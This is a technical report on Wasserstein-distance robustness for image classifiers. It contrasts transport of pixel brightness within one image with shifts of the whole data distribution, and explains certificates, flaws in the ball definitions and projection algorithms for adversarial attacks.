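# Wasserstein robustness for images: moving pixel mass within one image versus shifting the data distribution

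## Optimal transport and the two things it is used to measure

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies the lowest-cost way to turn one arrangement of mass into another. That minimum cost is the Wasserstein distance between the two arrangements, which computer scientists often call the earth mover's distance. The mass can be any quantity with a fixed total, and researchers who study the robustness of image classifiers have chosen two different quantities. Some treat the brightness of a single image as the mass and limit how far an attacker may move it from pixel to pixel. Others treat probability as the mass and limit how far the whole population of images that a classifier will meet may shift. Both groups write about Wasserstein balls and Wasserstein robustness, often with the same symbols, so it is easy to mistake one kind of result for the other. The mathematics is the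 same, but it is applied to different objects, so a proof about one is generally not a proof about the other.

### Classifiers, attacks and certificates

In this report, a classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. In this literature it is nearly always a neural network trained on images that people have labelled. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong label, although a person would see no relevant difference.

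A theorem needs a precise definition of a "slight" change, so researchers fix a threat model, which specifies the changes an adversary may make to the data. The traditional threat model limits changes in pixel values. In its most common version, no pixel may become brighter or darker by more than some small amount. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) thought this model was convenient but far from a full description of the changes that should not affect an image's label. For example, shifting an image sideways by one pixel can alter many pixel values drastically without changing its correct label. They proposed measuring the change by transport instead.

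A certificate is a proof that no change within the threat model can do more than a stated amount of harm. Certificates are appealing because defences without them have a poor record. Wong and colleagues recall that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to one 2018 conference before the review period was over. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, present certificates as the way out of this cycle of proposing defences and seeing them broken. For each image, one computes a radius within which every other image provably gets the same label. The proof covers only the changes that the threat model allows, so it matters what kind of distance the radius measures.

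### Transport plans, ground costs and orders

Suppose that mass totaling 1 sits at finitely many places and must be moved into a target arrangement that also totals 1. A transport plan is a table of nonnegative numbers giving the amount of mass that moves from each starting place to each destination. Each row must add up to the mass available at that starting place, and each column to the mass that the destination should receive. Mass at one place may be split among several destinations, an idea that *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) traces to Leonid Kantorovich's work on economic planning. Splitting ensures that a plan always exists, because the mass at each starting place can be divided among all the destinations in proportion to what they should receive.

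The ground cost is the cost of moving one unit of mass between two given places. A plan's total cost is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by its ground cost. Finding an optimal plan, one with the lowest total cost, is a linear program, which is an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The table can be very large, but most of its entries can be zero. Peyré shows that for n starting places and m destinations, some optimal plan always has at most n + m − 1 non-zero entries. For two images of 28 by 28 pixels, the table has 614,656 entries, and some optimal plan uses at most 1,567 of them.

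Wasserstein distances are the case in which the ground cost comes from a distance. For order p, where p is at least 1, the ground cost is the distance between the two places raised to the power p, and one takes the p-th root of the cheapest total at the end. Auricchio, Loli and Veneroni (2025), in *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance*, give the definition for finitely many places, which amounts to

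$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{x,y}\pi_{x,y}\,d(x,y)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where π runs over all transport plans from μ to ν, the entry π with subscripts x and y is the mass that moves from x to y, and d is the distance between places. At order 1 this is the average distance that a unit of mass travels. At order 2 it is the root mean square distance, so long moves weigh more heavily. The infinite order drops the averaging altogether. It is the longest move that any mass makes, under the plan that keeps this longest move as short as possible. How much mass makes the move is irrelevant, and a speck counts for as much as the whole pile.

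The order-p Wasserstein distance never decreases as p increases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, shows that the infinite-order distance is both the limit and the least upper bound of the finite-order distances. A ball of fixed radius therefore shrinks as the order increases. Any distribution within 0.1 of the center at order 2 is also within 0.1 at order 1, but one within 0.1 at order 1 can be much farther away at order 2. If all the mass starts at one point and a fraction t of it moves a distance D, the order-p distance between the original and new distributions is D times the p-th root of t. Moving 1% of the mass by 10 therefore gives a distance of 0.1 at order 1, 1 at order 2, and 10 at infinite order.

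### A single image as the pile

Dividing each pixel's brightness by the image's total brightness turns the image into a distribution of mass that sums to 1. The ground cost then depends on the distance between pixel positions. The resulting distance between two images is the image Wasserstein distance, and all images within a given distance of an original make up its image ball, though the rules for what counts as a valid image need care. For colour images, *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) specifies that mass moves only within a colour channel, so red brightness can move to another pixel but cannot become blue.

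In a row of four pixels, with neighbouring pixels a distance 1 apart, shifting the image (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) one pixel to the right gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). One transport plan moves each half of the mass by one pixel, so the total mass times distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Another plan leaves the mass on the second pixel in place and moves the mass on the first pixel to the third, for a total of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Every other plan is a mixture of these two, so the order-1 distance is 1.

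Levine and Feizi point out that in one dimension, the order-1 distance equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two images' running totals. These totals are 0.5, 1, 1, 1 before the slide and 0, 0.5, 1, 1 after it. They differ by 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which adds up to 1 and confirms the answer.

At higher orders the two plans are no longer equal. Moving half the mass two steps gives √(0.5 × 4), about 1.41, at order 2, and the longest move is 2. The plan with two one-step moves gives 1 at order 2, and its longest move is 1. The best plan therefore depends on the order, though the distance between these two images happens to be 1 at every order.

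Measuring changes by pixel value ranks them differently from measuring them by transport cost. The slide alters two of the four pixels by 0.5 each, while blurring the same image into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) alters no pixel by more than 0.25, yet both have an order-1 transport cost of 1. Wong and colleagues give a sharper example with a six-pixel image. Shifting it by one pixel changes the pixel values as much as possible but requires little transport. Turning every pixel slightly greyer barely changes the pixel values but requires much more transport, because some of the mass has to travel halfway across the image. According to *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020), attacks under pixel-value limits tend to disturb the background, whereas transport attacks redistribute existing mass.

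Wong and colleagues explain that an image ball of radius 0.1 allows moving 10% of the image's mass by one pixel. At order 1, the same radius also allows moving 1% of the mass by ten pixels.

### A population of images as the pile

Now let each place be a whole image together with its label. A data distribution assigns a probability to every labelled image, or in practice to every labelled image in a sample, and these probabilities total 1. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) define their threat model over such distributions. They start from the distribution that generates the data and set a ground cost for turning one labelled image into another. If only the images can be attacked, changing a label has infinite cost. The distribution ball contains all distributions within a given transport cost of the starting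 distribution. They want to control the worst expected loss over that ball, where the loss measures how badly the classifier does on one example.

This transport plan moves whole images rather than mass between pixels. An image's contents affect the plan only through its distance from other images, for instance the Euclidean distance between two images' pixel values.

Take a population of two equally likely images, A and B. Somebody replaces A by an altered version at distance 3 and leaves B alone. Half of the probability moves by 3 and half does not move:

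- At order 1 the distance is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
- At order 2 it is √(0.5 × 9), about 2.12.
- At infinite order it is 3.

Because the distance is a minimum over all plans, the figures 2.12 and 3 depend on where B lies. They hold if B is at least 3 away from both A and its altered version. If B were exactly halfway between those two images, a better plan would move A's probability to B and B's probability to the altered image. Each move would have length 1.5, so the distance would be 1.5 at every order. The second pixel in the four-pixel row plays the same intermediate role as B does here.

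The radius of a distribution ball at a finite order thus limits the combined change to the whole population. With an order-1 radius of 1.5, the adversary can move A alone by 3 or move both images by 1.5. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, explain that a clever attacker would leave alone the images that the classifier already gets wrong and those that would take a very large change to fool, and would change only the vulnerable ones. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, contrast pointwise attacks, which put one uniform bound on the change to every input, with distributional threat models, which let the size of the change vary from input to input.

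How far a single image can move depends heavily on the order. Among 1,000 equally likely images, an order-1 radius of 0.01 allows one image to move by 10 if all the others stay put. At order 2, that image can move only about 0.32. At infinite order, every image can move by up to 0.01. Peyré proves in general that an infinite-order ball around a finite sample gives each data point its own ball of the same radius, so the worst average loss is the average of each point's worst loss.

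A transport plan may also split one image's probability among several versions of it. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) describes an attack that does this. It collects candidate versions of each data point, including the original, and divides the point's probability among them to raise the expected loss as much as the budget allows. In a population, moving half of an image's probability to an altered version means that the altered version appears half of the times the original would have. An attacker with only a single file cannot make this kind of split.

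Papers use different conventions, so their radii are not directly comparable. Sinha and colleagues take no root at the end, and their usual ground cost is a squared distance. With the Euclidean distance, the two-image example therefore has a value of 4.5 in their units, whereas the order-2 distance is 2.12. Levine and Feizi also omit the root, but this makes no difference because they work at order 1. They measure the distance between pixels by counting horizontal and vertical steps, whereas Wong and colleagues use the straight-line distance. These two distances differ by a factor of at most √2, and Levine and Feizi rescale their certificates to allow for it.

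### What separates the two threat models

A pointwise guarantee is a proof that no allowed perturbation of a given image can change the prediction. A distributional guarantee is a proved bound on average loss or accuracy that holds for every distribution in a distribution ball. With a distributional guarantee of 90% accuracy on a population of 100 equally likely images, ten images chosen by the adversary may still be misclassified.

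| | Image ball | Distribution ball |
|---|---|---|
| What the mass is | Brightness, scaled to total 1 in one image | Probability, totalling 1 over the population |
| Where it sits | On the pixel positions of one image | On whole labelled images |
| What the ground cost compares | Two pixel positions | Two labelled images |
| What the radius limits | How far brightness moves inside one image | How far images move, averaged over the population at finite order |
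| Who plays the adversary | An attacker who alters one given image | An attacker who divides a budget among many images, or a natural change such as different lighting or weather |
| What a guarantee says | The prediction on this image is the same throughout its image ball | Average loss or accuracy stays within a stated bound throughout the distribution ball |

Wong and colleagues call the distributional work of Sinha and colleagues "relevant but orthogonal" to their own. They explain that both groups use the Wasserstein distance in adversarial training, but Sinha and colleagues use it to perturb the underlying data distribution, while Wong and colleagues use it as an attack model for each example. "Orthogonal" is accurate about what each group measures, but perhaps a little strong, since an attacker who alters every image in a test set also shifts the distribution of that test set.

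Kumar and colleagues, who certify classifiers against distribution shifts, also draw this distinction. They measure the Wasserstein distance between the distributions that images come from, whereas other attacks and defences use it to compare an image with its perturbed version. The image-level work they cite is the attack by Wong and colleagues and the certificate by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi. Levine and Feizi also co-wrote the distributional paper, so they have worked on both kinds of certificate. Elsewhere, the paper adds that its guarantees concern the classifier's overall accuracy, not the stability of any particular prediction.

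## The set of images within a transport budget

To check whether an altered image lies in the image ball around an original, one first rescales both images to total 1, so that each pixel holds a share of the mass. A cost matrix C, with one row and one column per pixel, holds the straight-line distance between every two pixels, so a step sideways costs 1 per unit of mass and a diagonal step about 1.41. With x for the original's shares and z for the altered image's shares, the altered image is in the ball of radius ε if

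$$\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,C_{ij}\ \le\ \epsilon\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j$$

where Π is the transport plan. This is the order-1 version, which most of the experiments use. Mass still stays within its colour channel.

The radius is therefore the share of mass moved multiplied by the distance it travels in pixels. MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels that are mostly black. If a digit's pixel values add up to 100, an attacker with a radius of 0.1 can move the equivalent of ten fully white pixels one position each.

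### How it differs from a limit on each pixel

The traditional limit on changes to pixel values also defines a set of images around the original, known as a norm ball. A row of six pixels, like the one Wong and colleagues used to compare the two threat models, shows how the sets differ. The row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) has three white pixels followed by three black ones. Sliding it one pixel to the right changes two pixels by the full range and has a transport cost of 1. Fading it to a uniform mid-grey changes every pixel by only half the range but has a transport cost of 1.5, because half of the mass moves three pixels.

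When both limits are 0.1, neither ball contains the other. The slightly greyed row (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is in the norm ball but outside the image ball, because its transport cost is 0.3. The row (1, 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) is in the image ball but outside the norm ball, because it changes two pixels by 0.3.

However, shifting a whole image by one pixel produces an image at a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1. The shift moves the center of mass by one pixel, and no transport plan can do that with less than one pixel of average travel. This distance is ten times the radius of 0.1, so the example that motivates the threat model is outside the ball. That radius only allows a tenth of the image's mass to move by one pixel.

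Summed over all pixels, the absolute changes in the pixels' shares of mass are at most twice the transport cost, because any mass that moves travels at least one pixel. Levine and Feizi call this bound trivial but sometimes tight. The reverse bound is much weaker and gets worse as images get larger, because even a small share of the mass can travel all the way across the image.

### Two flaws in the original definition

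Dividing an image's pixel values by their total discards information about overall brightness. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* exploits this with an attack that divides every pixel value by 30 and needs no optimization. Each pixel keeps its share of the total, so the dimmed image is at distance 0 from the original and lies in the ball at every radius. A network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist transport attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed MNIST test images, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits.

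Wong and colleagues' search procedure restored each image's original brightness, so it could not have produced these images. The flaw was in the written definition of the ball, and it matters most for certificates, because a proof covering that ball would have to cover images that are almost black.

The second flaw comes from the limits on pixel values. An image file has a darkest and a lightest value, usually scaled to 0 and 1, but a transport plan can move mass onto a pixel that is already white. Attacks commonly dealt with this by clipping, which replaces any value above 1 with 1. Clipping is harmless in a norm ball because the original pixel is between 0 and 1, so the altered pixel can only move closer to it. In an image ball, however, clipping removes mass, and rescaling the remainder to total 1 changes pixels far from the clipped one.

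For example, moving 0.3 from the first pixel of the row (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) to the second gives (0.7, 1.3, 0, 0, 0, 1), at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the original. Clipping the second pixel to 1 reduces the total from 3 to 2.7. After rescaling, the last pixel holds 37% of the mass instead of 33%, although the attack moved no mass to it. The distance from the original is now 0.22, more than double the budget.

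In the same paper, clipping put images over budget by 50% on average, and by over 200% in some cases, when the attack was strong enough to reach the edge of the ball. The earlier attack often used less than half of its budget, so its images rarely ended up outside the ball. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* defines the distance only between images of equal total mass, so under that definition the distance is undefined once clipping has removed some mass.

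Enforcing the limit on pixel values weakened that paper's strongest attack on MNIST at radius 0.1. The network's accuracy was 42.6% when pixels could exceed white, and 63.4% after a final step brought the images back into the valid range. MNIST digits contain many white pixels, so an unconstrained transport plan can easily exceed the limit.

### The corrected ball and what it leaves out

The corrected definition in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* adds two conditions:

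$$\sum_i b_i=\sum_i a_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0\le b_i\le 1\ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

Here a and b are the pixel values of the original and altered images before rescaling. The altered image must stay within the transport budget, have the same total brightness as the original, and keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Enforcing all three conditions during a search requires a special projection algorithm.

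The conditions make the ball depend on the image's brightness. If the pixel values add up to 100, no pixel can hold more than 1% of the mass, and a white pixel can receive mass only if at least as much leaves it. The ball around an entirely white image contains only that image, because every pixel is already at its maximum. The ball around an entirely black image is undefined, because normalizing the image would mean dividing by zero.

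Any change to an image's total light, such as dimming, brightening or a longer exposure, now puts it outside the ball at every radius. A classifier that is robust throughout the ball may therefore still fail on a photograph taken at dusk. Ordinary camera noise also nearly always puts an image outside the ball, because random pixel errors almost never sum to exactly zero.

The paper's formula for colour images rescales each channel separately and adds up the three distances, while the corrected definition fixes only the total mass over all channels. Read literally, this lets an attacker dim the red channel and brighten the blue one by the same amount without using any of the transport budget. The algorithm should not produce such images, because a plan that moves mass only within channels leaves each channel's total unchanged. Requiring each channel to keep its original mass would be cleaner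 and would rule out these colour shifts.

In *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Subramanyam instead drops the equal-mass rule, arguing that images are not naturally probability distributions and that rescaling them into distributions loses information. The paper uses unbalanced transport, in which a plan may leave some mass unaccounted for, with a penalty for the mismatch. This brings changes in brightness back into the threat model, but how much an attacker can dim an image now depends on the weight of the penalty as well as on the radius. Subramanyam notes that the resulting distances are not comparable with those from the equal-mass definitions.

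### Plans that only allow short moves

A full transport plan has an entry for every pair of pixels. For an ImageNet photograph with 224 by 224 pixels and three channels, the plan has billions of entries, too many to fit in the memory of most graphics processors. Attacks therefore often use local transport, in which mass can move only within a small square around its starting pixel. With a 5-by-5 square, each pixel has at most 25 destinations, and the plan shrinks to fewer than 4 million entries.

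Every image that a local plan reaches within the budget is also in the full ball, so attacks found this way are valid. But local plans miss part of the ball, because no mass can move more than two pixels horizontally or vertically. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* points out that this limits translations to two pixels. At a radius of 0.1, the budget already excludes whole-image translations, and the restriction excludes long moves of small amounts of mass, such as moving 1% of the mass ten pixels.

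At large radii, only the restriction to local moves limits the attacker. The longest possible move in a 5-by-5 square is two pixels along and two down, about 2.83 pixels, so raising the radius above 2.83 gives the attacker no new images. If a classifier survives a local attack with a nominal radius of 5, that is no evidence about the images in the ball of radius 5 that local plans cannot reach.

### How much of the budget pixel noise uses

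Independent noise in every pixel is a useful test of what the distance measures, because it alters the whole image without moving anything recognizable. In *Particle picking with an earth mover's seminorm*, Moshe, Moscovich and colleagues (2026) explain why the transport distance for such noise is relatively small. In pure noise, pixels that are too bright usually lie close to pixels that are too dark, so the excess mass only has to move a short way, whereas large bright or dark regions require long moves.

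In *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images*, Lager, Mordant and Moscovich (2026) worked out how the distance grows with the noise. They added Gaussian noise to every pixel, then subtracted the average noise to keep the total brightness fixed. This can make some pixels negative, so they extended the distance by counting negative mass in one image as positive mass in the other. They also let mass cross from one edge of the image to the opposite edge.

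For two noisy copies of the same image, they proved that the expected order-1 distance grows linearly with the standard deviation of the noise. Their grid has width 1, so one multiplies by the number of pixels per side to get the units used here. Write c for the standard deviation of the noise as a fraction of the average pixel brightness. For an image of n by n pixels, the bounds become

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\pi}}\ \le\ \text{expected distance in pixels}\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt2\,\log_2 n+1/\sqrt2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\;c$$

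For a 32-by-32 image and 10% noise, the expected distance is between 0.06 and 0.84. Even the lower figure is more than half of a 0.1 budget.

The leniency is easier to see in large images, because the upper bound grows only with the logarithm of the width. At 1,024 pixels per side, 10% noise changes an image by a Wasserstein distance of at most about 1.6. Darkening the left half of a uniform image of that size by 10% and brightening the right half by 10% changes it by 12.8 if mass can cross the edges and 25.6 if it cannot.

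At order 2, the distance grows with the square root of the noise level, which Lager and colleagues confirmed in simulations on 32-by-32 microscopy images. They consider this an advantage when comparing very noisy images. In one experiment, order 2 tolerated about 3.5 times as much noise as order 1 before the distance caused by noise matched that caused by a genuine shift. A small attack budget, however, permits less noise at order 2, because cutting the noise to a quarter only halves the distance. An order-2 radius of 0.1 allows only 1% of the mass to move by one pixel, compared with 10% at order 1.

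Noise can even reduce the distance between two images. Lager and colleagues compared two images, each with one bright pixel, placed far apart. At orders above 1, the distance dipped as they added noise to both images. The noise puts mass between the two bright pixels, so the best plan can replace one long move with many short ones. This doesn't reduce the distance at order 1, because ten one-pixel moves add as much to the distance as one ten-pixel move.

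### A distance between patches

*Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar name for a different quantity. The method cuts each image into patches at several scales and weights them equally, so the mass being moved consists of patches rather than brightness or a population of images. The ground cost compares the contents of two patches pixel by pixel and ignores where the patches are.

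Rearranging patches therefore adds nothing to the internal distance. Swapping the two-pixel halves of the row (1, 1, 0, 0) gives an internal distance of 0, but an image Wasserstein distance of 2, because all of the brightness moves two pixels. This suits Wang and colleagues, who want altered images that keep the meaning of the original but may look quite different. Their method can turn a photograph of a volcano into pictures with several volcanoes in other places and sizes. It also does not strictly confine these pictures to a ball of fixed radius. Robustness to their attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness within the image ball, and a certificate for the image ball gives little assurance against their attack.

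### Converting radii between papers

Papers on the image ball report its radius in different ways. The table shows how four of them would express the same change, in which 10% of the brightness of a 28-by-28 digit moves one pixel sideways.

| Work | Unit of the radius | Value for this change |
|---|---|---|
| *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* | Share of mass times pixels travelled | 0.1 |
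| Levine and Feizi, after rescaling to straight-line distance | Share of mass times pixels travelled | 0.1 |
| *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, in its accuracy tables | The same, times the number of pixels in the image | 78.4 |
| Lager and colleagues | Share of mass times distance, with the image's width as 1 | 0.0036 |

A radius printed as 100 for MNIST in the tables of the paper in the third row is thus 100/784, or about 0.128. The conversion is ambiguous for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, because the paper does not specify whether it multiplies by the number of pixel positions (1,024) or pixel values (3,072). A printed radius of 100 could therefore mean 0.098 or 0.033. The code for *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* avoids this ambiguity by recording unscaled radii, such as 0.005.

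For colour images, the distance can also depend on how the channels are combined. If each of three equally bright channels moves 10% of its mass by one pixel, the distance is 0.3 when the channels' separate distances are added and 0.1 when the moved mass is measured as a fraction of the whole image's brightness.

Even in the same units, radii for different datasets are hard to compare, because the budget is a share of the image's total brightness. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* tests MNIST at radii from 0.1 upwards but CIFAR-10 only up to 0.005. A CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 values average one half has a total brightness of 1,536, so a radius of 0.005 lets an attacker move about 7.7 units of brightness by one pixel. For an MNIST digit with a total of 100, a radius of 0.1 allows 10 units. These amounts are similar, although the radii differ by a factor of 20.

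## Searching for an adversarial image within the budget

Most strong attacks on image classifiers use projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from the original image and computes the gradient of the loss, a list showing how fast the loss on the correct label rises as each pixel gets brighter. This normally requires access to the network's weights. A step along the gradient raises the loss but may leave the allowed set, so the attacker then projects the result, replacing it with the nearest allowed image. One iteration is

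$$x^{(t+1)}=\operatorname{proj}\big(x^{(t)}+\operatorname{step}(\nabla\ell(x^{(t)}))\big)$$

where x with superscript t is the image after t iterations and ℓ is the loss. Since the loss goes up, this is really ascent, but the name has stuck. The attacker repeats the two operations until the label changes or the iterations run out.

When the threat model limits the change to each pixel, projection is trivial. If no pixel may change by more than 0.1 and a step takes one from 0.5 to 0.73, its value goes back to 0.6, whatever the other pixels are doing. In the image ball, the pixels depend on each other, because mass that arrives at one must have left another. Just checking whether an image is in the ball means solving a linear program. Finding the nearest image in the ball means searching over images and transport plans together:

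$$\min_{z,\ \Pi\ge0}\ \tfrac12\lVert w-z\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\epsilon$$

Here x is the original image, w is the image after the gradient step and z is the projected image, with pixel values expressed as shares of the total mass. The attacker must solve this problem after every gradient step on every image, and general-purpose solvers are too slow for that. The attacks below differ mainly in how they carry out the projection or avoid it.

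### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made the projection affordable by solving a slightly different problem. They added an entropy term, so that the objective becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-z\rVert_2^2+\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$$

with the same constraints. The entropy term is smallest when the plan spreads mass evenly over many destinations. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the larger it is, the closer the solution is to the true projection. Their settings were 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10.

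The entropy term makes the best plan unique and gives it a simple form. To find it, one attaches a multiplier, or dual variable, to each constraint: α for the row sums (one value per starting pixel), β for the column sums (one value per destination pixel) and a single number ψ for the budget. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\Pi_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j},\qquad z_j=w_j-\frac{\beta_j}{\lambda}$$

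The variable ψ sets the penalty on transport. As ψ rises, the plan entries for long moves shrink exponentially. For an MNIST digit, the search involves 1,569 dual variables instead of more than 600,000 plan entries.

The method takes its name from Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until both have the required sums. Projected Sinkhorn adds a step for the budget. Each round updates the three sets of dual variables in turn, keeping the other two fixed:

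1. The α update rescales each row so that it adds up to the mass at its starting pixel:

$$\alpha_i=\log x_i-\log\sum_j e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1+\beta_j}$$

2. The β update makes each column add up to the new pixel value. In the ordinary algorithm the column totals are known in advance, but here the total z depends on β itself. Writing S for the column sum before scaling by β, the equation to solve is

$$e^{\beta_j}S_j=w_j-\frac{\beta_j}{\lambda},\qquad S_j=\sum_i e^{\alpha_i-\psi C_{ij}-1}$$

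The unknown appears both inside and outside the exponential, so elementary functions cannot solve the equation. The Lambert W function can. It is the inverse of the function that takes t to t times e to the power t, and the solution is

$$\beta_j=\lambda w_j-W\big(\lambda S_j e^{\lambda w_j}\big)$$

3. The ψ update compares the plan's cost with the budget. It has no closed-form solution, so the algorithm takes a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the dual objective to estimate the right price:

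$$\psi\leftarrow\psi+\frac{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\Pi_{ij}-\epsilon}{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2\,\Pi_{ij}}$$

A plan that costs too much raises the price, and a plan that costs less than the budget lowers it, though never below zero.

When the values stop changing, the attacker computes the image z from w and β. Every pixel is positive because z equals the Lambert value divided by λ, and the Lambert function is positive for positive inputs.

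Each round processes the whole table, so the computation grows with the square of the number of pixels. Local transport in a 5-by-5 square reduces the table for an MNIST digit to at most 19,600 entries. The Lambert step is still fairly slow because it requires solving a separate equation for every pixel. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* reports that this step took 26% of the running time on MNIST and 32% on ImageNet, measured on one graphics card.

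### Keeping pixels within the valid range

Projected Sinkhorn has no upper limit on pixel values, which led to the clipping problem. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* adds an upper limit to the projection. Since the algorithm works with each pixel's share of the total mass, the limit for each pixel is 1 divided by the original image's total brightness.

This constrained Sinkhorn algorithm adds a fourth set of dual variables, φ, with one nonnegative value per pixel. With r for the limit, the updates and the recovered image become

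$$\phi_j=\max\big(0,\ \lambda(w_j-r)-\beta_j\big),\qquad z_j=w_j-\frac{\beta_j+\phi_j}{\lambda}$$

If the Lambert step gives a pixel no more than r, φ is zero and the result is kept. If it gives more, the algorithm instead chooses β so that the column adds up to exactly r, and φ accounts for the difference.

The extra constraint slows convergence. On one graphics card, attacking the MNIST test set took 34 minutes with the original projection and 78 minutes with the constrained one. Starting each constrained projection from the previous one's dual variables cut this to 38 minutes, because consecutive gradient steps involve similar projection problems. The algorithm stops only when the plan exceeds the budget by less than 1% and the pixel shares sum to within 0.01 of 1.

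The constrained projection did not make the attack stronger by itself. Against an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the average radius needed to change an image's label was 0.443 with the original projection and 0.460 with the constrained one. Changing the gradient step as well reduced it to 0.135. The original attack used only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the step changed every pixel by the same amount. The new step is proportional to the gradient, which concentrates the change on the pixels that affect the loss most. It is also much larger and can change a single pixel by 6% of the image's mass. For a digit with a total mass of 100, that is the brightness of six white pixels. A step this large would often push pixels past white, so it depends on a projection that enforces the limit.

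### How the entropy term uses up the budget

Projected Sinkhorn's other weakness is that it often returns an image well inside the ball, even when the nearest allowed image is on the boundary. The budget limits the transport cost of the plan that the algorithm finds, and a plan that spreads mass widely can have a transport cost far above the minimum.

If a plan moves 0.1 units of brightness from each white pixel in the row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) to each of its neighbours, the exchanges between white pixels cancel out. The row changes only at the edge, becoming (1, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The plan moves 0.5 units by one pixel, but moving 0.1 units from the third pixel to the fourth would have produced the same image, so the plan uses five times as much of the budget as the change requires.

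*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* measured this effect on two random 20-by-20 images 0.797 apart. Projecting the second image onto the ball of radius 0.5 around the first should give an image at a distance of exactly 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn returned images at distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the second image was already in the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

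This makes small gradient steps nearly useless, because each projection moves the image back towards the original. When an image is already close to its correct projection, the quadratic term is near zero, so the entropy term dominates the objective. The quadratic term matters more after a large step, which probably explains why projected Sinkhorn needs large steps to make progress, even though they make the search unstable.

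Increasing λ helps up to a point. The entropy term grows with the number of pixels, so larger images need a larger λ. But as λ increases, the algorithm takes more rounds to converge, and eventually the calculation fails with numerical overflow.

In a check on 100 MNIST images with a budget of 0.5 and the original setting of λ, projected Sinkhorn produced adversarial images at an average distance of only 0.11 from the originals. The attack searched a ball about a fifth of the stated size.

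### Exact projection by bisection

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* removes the approximation by searching over transport plans instead of images. Any plan that starts from the original image and stays within the budget gives an image in the ball, and the plan's column sums are that image's pixel values. The gradient is also easy to compute, because adding mass to a pixel has the same effect on the loss wherever the mass comes from.

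After a gradient step on the table, the attacker needs the nearest valid table. Without the budget, the attacker could correct each row separately by subtracting the same number from every entry and replacing negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the row has the right sum. The budget links the rows, so the method again puts a penalty ψ on transport. For a given ψ, it subtracts ψ times the ground cost from each entry and then corrects the rows. If the resulting plan is over budget, ψ must increase. Otherwise, it can decrease.

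Suppose all the mass is on the first of two neighbouring pixels, the budget is 0.2, and a gradient step has changed the row of the plan from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6). If the Lagrange multiplier for the budget is 0, subtracting 0.3 from both entries makes the row sum to 1 again and gives (0.7, 0.3). This moves 0.3 of the mass to the second pixel, which is over budget. A multiplier of 0.5 first lowers the row to (1, 0.1), and subtracting 0.05 from both entries then gives (0.95, 0.05), which uses only a quarter of the budget. The right multiplier is between 0 and 0.5. Bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, leads to a multiplier of 0.2 and the plan (0.8, 0.2).

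The exact method, called dual projection, halves the interval with each test, and 15 tests were usually enough to find the Lagrange multiplier for the transport budget to within about 0.0001. Projected Sinkhorn took between 33 and 116 rounds in most of the same experiments. One dual projection test was also five to seven times faster than one Sinkhorn round on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though on ImageNet the comparison depended on the graphics card.

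The projection is exact, but the search for an adversarial image is not. A neural network's loss can have many local peaks, and gradient steps may end at one far below the highest. An image may therefore still have an adversarial example in its ball even when an attack using dual projection fails to find one.

### The Frank-Wolfe attack

The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, needs no projection. *SAIF* (2022) uses it for attacks that change few pixels and gives its key advantage as keeping every intermediate result in the allowed set. Each iteration replaces the loss with a linear approximation and finds the allowed plan that raises this approximation most. The attacker then takes a weighted average of the current plan and the new one. This average satisfies the constraints because both plans do.

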